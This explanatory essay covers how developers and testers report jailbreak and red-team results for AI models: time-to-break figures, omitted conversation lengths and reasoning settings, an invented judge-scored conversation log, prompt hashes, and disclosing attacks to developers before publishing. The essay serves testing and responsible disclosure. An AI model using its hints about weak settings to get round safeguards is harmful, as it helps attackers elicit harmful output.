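A system card, or model card, is a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. Some cards give the time experts needed, such as six hours for GPT-5.5's original cyber safeguards. According to CNAS, Claude Fable 5's card gives a time in days for multi-turn agentic work.

These figures can't show which model is harder to break, because "days" could mean calendar days or days of work. A team of four can do four days of work in one calendar day.

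Some system cards, such as OpenAI's October 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 card, give rates without conversation lengths. Without the lengths, an improvement in the overall rate can hide a lack of progress in long conversations.

Reports may omit model settings more often. Cisco said in May 2026 that it knew of no public benchmark or model card that captured a change as large as the one it found between Grok's two reasoning settings. Cisco publishes its own leaderboard, so it has an interest in finding gaps in others' reporting. But a developer can easily answer the criticism by publishing results for each setting customers can choose.

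### Publishing the counts without the prompts

Testers can report almost all of the details in the list without publishing the wording of a jailbreak. This matters because the main objection to fuller reporting is that it could help attackers. Publishing the wording of a working jailbreak gives it to everyone, including people who could never have found it. An invented log with one line per conversation shows how much a tester could publish without the wording. In this log, a judge scores each reply from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counts as a failure and ends the conversation.

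| Goal | Conversation | Queries sent | Turns kept | Highest score | Turn of highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | First | 9 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 17 | Second | 9 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 18 | First | 10 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 19 | First | 4 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

The model failed on two of three goals (67%), in two of four conversations (50%) and on two of 32 queries (6%). With a limit of five turns, it would have failed on only one goal. If a score of 4 had counted as a failure, it would have failed on all three. Readers can calculate all of this without seeing a prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues say that researchers often cannot correct a comparison afterwards unless they kept records this detailed.

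MLCommons already publishes results without publishing the attacks. Goel and colleagues published scores for anonymous models, described the attacks privately to the models' owners, and withheld even the titles of the papers the attacks came from. They recommend the common software security practice of telling the company first and typically waiting 30, 60 or 90 days before publishing.

Their log also includes hashes, short codes calculated from a text that change if the text changes. A tester could publish a prompt's hash and later prove to a reviewer which prompt the test used. This is less safe for a very short prompt, because an attacker could guess the words and check each guess against the hash.

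Publishing the counts can give attackers some help. Anyone who reads that Grok failed 88% of the time with reasoning off knows which setting to try first. But an attacker could learn this by testing both settings, and a company choosing a setting might never think to check. If a figure would point attackers to a serious weakness that the developer can fix quickly, the tester could withhold the figure until the fix is ready.

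When testers keep their prompts secret, readers can't check whether the requests were harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues could identify the harmless questions about dating apps only because the earlier researchers had published their prompts. Testers could reduce this problem by publishing the goals in general terms and letting an independent reviewer read the full conversations in private.
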